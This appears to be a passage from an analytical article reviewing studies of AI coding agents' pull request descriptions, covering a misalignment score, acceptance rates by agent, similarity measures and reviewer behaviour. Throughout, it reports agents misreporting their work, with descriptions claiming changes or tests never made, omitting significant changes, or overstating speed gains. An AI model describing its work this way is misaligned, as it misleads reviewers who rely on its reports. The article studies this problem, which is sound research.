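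Suppose an agent at the online shop writes that it has corrected the delivery fee and added tests, but the diff changes only the pricing code. With invented values of 0.9 for scope, 0 for file type and 1 for task type, the PR scores 0.27 + 0 + 0.30 = 0.57, so the method flags it. The method flags any PR with a 0 for file type, because the other two parts add up to at most 0.60. A PR whose only 0 is for scope or task type can still score 0.70 and pass.

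If the agent had added a test file for something unrelated, the file-type value could be 1 and the score would be 0.97. The original delivery change would probably also score close to 1, because its description is short, like its diff, mentions tests that exist, and reads like a bug fix. The score does not depend on whether the description mentions the swap from `payable` to `subtotal`.

To choose the threshold, two of the researchers read 600 PRs and labelled each one aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. They agreed closely (κ = 0.892). The score had a precision of 0.742 and a recall of 0.548, which implies that it flagged 23 of the 42 misaligned PRs and wrongly flagged 8 others.

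The score may miss a larger share of misaligned PRs in the full dataset than in the 600-PR sample, which had a higher proportion of low-scoring PRs. It flagged 31 of the 600 (5.2%), compared with 1.7% of the full dataset. Of the 569 it didn't flag, 19 were misaligned. If that rate held for all unflagged PRs, about 4.6% of the full dataset would be misaligned, and the score would have caught fewer than a third of the misaligned PRs. This estimate is rough because the researchers chose the 600 partly by score, so the unflagged ones may not be typical.

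### What the descriptions got wrong

Gong and colleagues sorted 432 partially or fully misaligned PRs into eight types. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that the agent hadn't made, which the paper calls phantom changes. In another 22.0%, the description understated the scope by leaving out significant changes, and 18.8% had placeholder or incomplete text. The omission in the delivery change would be a small case of understated scope.

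These shares describe the 432 hand-sorted PRs, which include some that the score didn't flag. They also depend on the mix of agents. Phantom changes made up 74.0% of Copilot's cases, while understated scope was the most common problem for Cursor (52.8%) and Devin (41.0%).

Some of the PRs flagged for "phantom changes" seem to be work that never got done, rather than lies about finished work. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress), "[Failed]" and "I'm starting to work on it". They don't report how many of the flagged PRs had an empty diff. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, confirm that agents sometimes leave such PRs behind. They studied 306 rejected bug fixes from the same dataset and attributed 23 of the rejections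 to agent failure, a category that includes PRs with no commits.

### Why projects accepted so few of them

| Agent | PRs | Flagged | Flagged PRs accepted | Other PRs accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 (8.7%) | 8 (3.4%) | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 (4.5%) | 21 (67.7%) | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 (0.9%) | 1 (50.0%) | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 (0.8%) | 80 (62.5%) | 87.2% |
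| Devin | 2,891 | 11 (0.4%) | 5 (45.5%) | 58.3% |
| All five | 23,247 | 406 (1.7%) | 115 (28.3%) | 80.0% |
| All except Copilot | 20,572 | 172 (0.8%) | 107 (62.2%) | 82.5% |

Copilot produced more than half of the flagged PRs, and projects accepted only eight of Copilot's. Without Copilot, the gap in acceptance shrinks from 52 points to 20. Part of the original gap exists because projects accepted a smaller share of Copilot's PRs in general. If projects had accepted each agent's flagged PRs at the same rate as its other PRs, they would have accepted about 69% of all flagged PRs. Most of the rest of the gap comes from the low acceptance rate of Copilot's flagged PRs. If many of those were empty or abandoned, there was nothing to merge, whatever the reviewer thought of the description.

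Some of the remaining 20 points may reflect reviewers' judgment. Flagged PRs were accepted less often than others for every agent, although the difference was statistically significant only for Copilot and Codex. They were also less likely to be accepted in a regression that controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change (p < 0.001). If reviewers had approved PRs just because they believed the descriptions, flagged PRs should have been accepted about as often as the others. Reviewers do sometimes catch a mismatch, and Abujadallah and colleagues quote one who wrote that "this PR is not doing what it says".

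The results suggest that reviewers don't believe every description they read. Similarly, few of the practitioners Rahman and colleagues asked said they would approve an AI-written PR on an explanation alone. But a mismatch between description and code can be correlated with rejection for other reasons. An agent that loses track of its task may write both a bad description and bad code, and a reviewer could reject the code without reading the description.

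Many rejections include no recorded judgment. In Abujadallah and colleagues' sample, 17.3% of the rejected fixes were closed for inactivity, and 49.3% had no clear reason. Only 5.6% were rejected because the fix was wrong or incomplete. Gong and colleagues' flagged PRs averaged fewer reviews than the others (0.42 against 0.74) and fewer comments (0.37 against 0.64). Reviewers may have closed some of them at a glance, but these figures don't suggest that long investigations exposed false claims.

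Acceptance is also weak evidence that a reviewer believed the description. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of the agent PRs in AIDev's popular projects had no recorded review. The share with no visible human review rose to 84% when PRs reviewed only by other agents were included, though a maintainer can read a PR without leaving a trace. In other cases, including 6,337 PRs whose test results were analysed in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, the person who merged the change had also requested it. If they followed the work from the start, they may know what the code does without relying on the description.

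The score misses subtler errors. A description can mention the right files, have a suitable length and still be wrong about what the code does. The score counts such a PR as consistent, which puts it in the comparison group, where projects accepted 80.0% of PRs. Gong and colleagues' results could therefore look the same even if reviewers believed every subtle false claim. To find out how such claims affect acceptance, someone would have to identify them by reading or running the code, then compare the acceptance rate of those PRs with that of similar PRs whose descriptions are accurate.

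Gong and colleagues also report that flagged PRs took longer to merge, averaging 55.8 hours against 16.0, and describe the difference as about 40 wasted hours per PR. These figures measure waiting time, which is a poor guide to how long anyone spent reviewing. A few PRs also raise the average considerably. The paper's breakdown by agent covers 112 of the 115 flagged PRs that projects accepted, and those 112 averaged about 34 hours. For the overall average to be 55.8, the other three must have averaged about five weeks.

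### Why 1.7% and 37% don't conflict

Yang and colleagues checked work reports against session records and got a figure of 37.24%, more than twenty times the share of PRs that Gong and colleagues flagged. The missed cases explain little of this difference, since even the rough estimate above is only 4.6%.

The two studies got different results mainly because they looked for different things. Gong and colleagues scored each description as a whole, based on its length, its wording and the kinds of file it mentions. They set the threshold to find clear misalignment and treated partially aligned PRs as aligned. Yang and colleagues checked each claim separately and counted a report as unfaithful if it contained even one unfaithful claim. The reports used to test their detector contained almost six checkable claims each, so each report had several chances to be counted.

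In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent made a false claim about an edit that the score could miss. The agent reported that it had updated seven places in an app, including a button on a chart, with a new tooltip (a short explanation that appears when the user points at something). It had created the tooltip and imported it into the chart's file, but had never placed it on the button. A check of file types would still find a change in the expected file.

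Many other claims can't be checked against a diff, because a diff doesn't show where code was pushed or the state of a running service. Often someone has to run the software to find out whether a change works as described.

The two studies also used different material (public PRs and shared coding sessions), so subtracting one rate from the other wouldn't show how many false claims the score missed.

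*Below the Stopwatch* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,343 agent PRs that aimed to make Python software faster or less resource-intensive. Of these, 57.3% supported the claimed improvement with reasoning alone or not at all, and 16.5% cited a benchmark, which requires running the code.

To test a claim, the researchers gave a separate agent the code from before and after the change, but not the PR description. The agent wrote a program to run the changed code, and the researchers timed both versions repeatedly. They counted a PR as faster only if the typical running time fell by at least 5% and every run of the new version was faster than every run of the old one. Of the 82 PRs analysed so far, 32 were faster, 28 showed no clear change and 22 were slower.

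In one of the slower cases, the agent changed a photo app to use thumbnails prepared in advance. The test put 500 unrelated files in the thumbnail folder, and the running time rose from 0.90 to 10.19 seconds, probably because the new version kept listing the folder's contents. A reviewer could have confirmed from the diff that the app now used prepared thumbnails and still been wrong about the effect on speed.

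Of the 14 PRs that cited a benchmark, 8 were faster, compared with 12 of the 38 that offered only reasoning. These results are preliminary. Up to 15 of the 82 PRs came from a single project, and tests written by an agent may not resemble normal use. For example, a change that helps only with large files would show no benefit in a test with small ones. If the difference holds up in the full study, a benchmark in a description would be stronger evidence for a reviewer than a plausible explanation.

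### Similar text can still be false

Two other studies used text similarity to compare agents' descriptions with people's. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) examined 24,014 merged agent PRs and 5,081 merged human ones. One of its measures, TF-IDF, counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. Another uses a model called CodeBERT to compare the description and the diff as vectors. The study of redundant code compared functions in the same way.

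| Average similarity of description and diff | Agents | People |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shared words (TF-IDF) | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Meaning (CodeBERT) | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Agents score slightly higher on both, and Ogenrwot and Businge conclude that the agents' descriptions are generally consistent with the code. A score of 0.94 may not mean near-perfect agreement, since even the lowest-scoring agent PR got 0.72. The paper doesn't report CodeBERT scores for descriptions paired with the wrong diff, so it's hard to say how much agreement 0.94 represents.

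Even a good similarity measure would mostly capture whether two texts are about the same thing. For example, one description of the delivery change might state that the shop now applies the €50 limit before vouchers, and another that it applies the limit after them. Only the first is true, but they would probably score about the same against the diff because both mention delivery, vouchers and the limit. In a longer description, one false sentence among ten accurate ones would lower the similarity even less.

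Gong and colleagues tried to find misaligned PRs with a measure of this kind, based on a different model. In their 600 hand-labelled PRs, it correctly flagged 33 of the 42 misaligned ones but wrongly flagged more than 360 others. It flagged 60.0% of the PRs in the full dataset.

Ogenrwot and Businge's sample also leaves out many of the worst descriptions, because it includes only merged PRs with a usable diff, which would exclude any PR with an empty diff. Projects turned down 72% of the PRs that Gong and colleagues flagged.

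*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared descriptions with commit messages, the short notes attached to each commit. The typical similarity was 0.86 for agents and 0.88 for people. This measures whether the two accounts agree. If an agent writes "add voucher tests" in both, they match whether or not the tests exist.

For a closer comparison with the code, Pham and Ghaleb had a model write a commit message from each diff and compared it with the real one. Agents did better on this measure, scoring 0.72 against 0.68. Pham and Ghaleb suggest that agents describe single steps well but are worse at summarizing a whole PR. They acknowledge that their scores may not fully capture factual correctness.

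They also looked for features that predict a good description, which they defined as one with a similarity of at least 0.9 to the commit messages. The best predictors were longer commit messages, longer titles and longer descriptions, so they suggest that maintainers use length to pick out weak descriptions. This might help with placeholders. But an agent can easily write at length about work it hasn't done, and a reviewer who treats length as a sign of accuracy would be relying on another surface cue. (The agents' PRs in this dataset date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the rates for each agent may be out of date.)

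Asking a model to judge the PR doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Dautovi and Wu compared 1,454 agent PRs with human PRs from the same projects, and asked whether each contained suitable evidence that someone had checked the work. They used a model to judge three kinds of evidence and a fixed rule to judge the fourth, unit tests. The rule used only the changed files and the project's file list, so the description's wording couldn't affect that result.

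Agents led by 16 to 18 points on the three kinds of evidence that the model judged, and by 6 points on unit tests. After adjustment for linked issues, included tests and the size of the change, their lead was 7 to 11 points on those three kinds and had disappeared for unit tests. Dautovi and Wu conclude that the model's verdicts partly reflect how a PR is presented. The real gap between agents and people may also be larger for some kinds of evidence than for others. The tool wasn't reliable enough to settle this, since it agreed with the human labels at most 60% of the time on any kind of evidence, below the 80% that the researchers had required in advance.

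### Description style and merging

Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, studied how the style of a PR's description relates to what happens to the PR. (A different team compared Claude Code's merge rate with people's.) They measured features such as length, headings, lists, code samples, emojis and polite phrases in 33,596 PRs. Codex often used headings and lists. Claude Code and Copilot wrote long descriptions, and Cursor wrote mostly plain text with more polite phrases.

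| Agent | Merged | Median time until merged or closed |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 0.02 hours |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 0.90 hours |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 1.95 hours |
| Devin | 53.8% | 8.91 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 13.0 hours |

Codex had the most structured descriptions, the highest merge rate and the shortest times. Structure might help reviewers understand a change, or might simply reassure them, but it probably had little to do with the speed. A time of 0.02 hours is little more than a minute, and few reviewers could check a change that quickly, however well the description was laid out. The developers may have read the code before the PR opened, or merged it without reading it.

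Codex's PRs were also smaller and contained fewer commits. With only five agents, anything distinctive about Codex will appear linked to fast merging. Comparing structured and unstructured descriptions by the same agent, in the same project and for similar changes, would better show whether structure matters. Watanabe and colleagues don't claim that structure caused the differences, and suggest that the structured PRs may have contained simpler changes or better code.

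Reviewers' comments on style don't predict well whether a PR will be merged. Cursor's PRs drew the largest share of negative comments but had the second-highest merge rate. According to Watanabe and colleagues, negative comments often concern how a PR is presented, and a reviewer can complain about a description and still merge the code.
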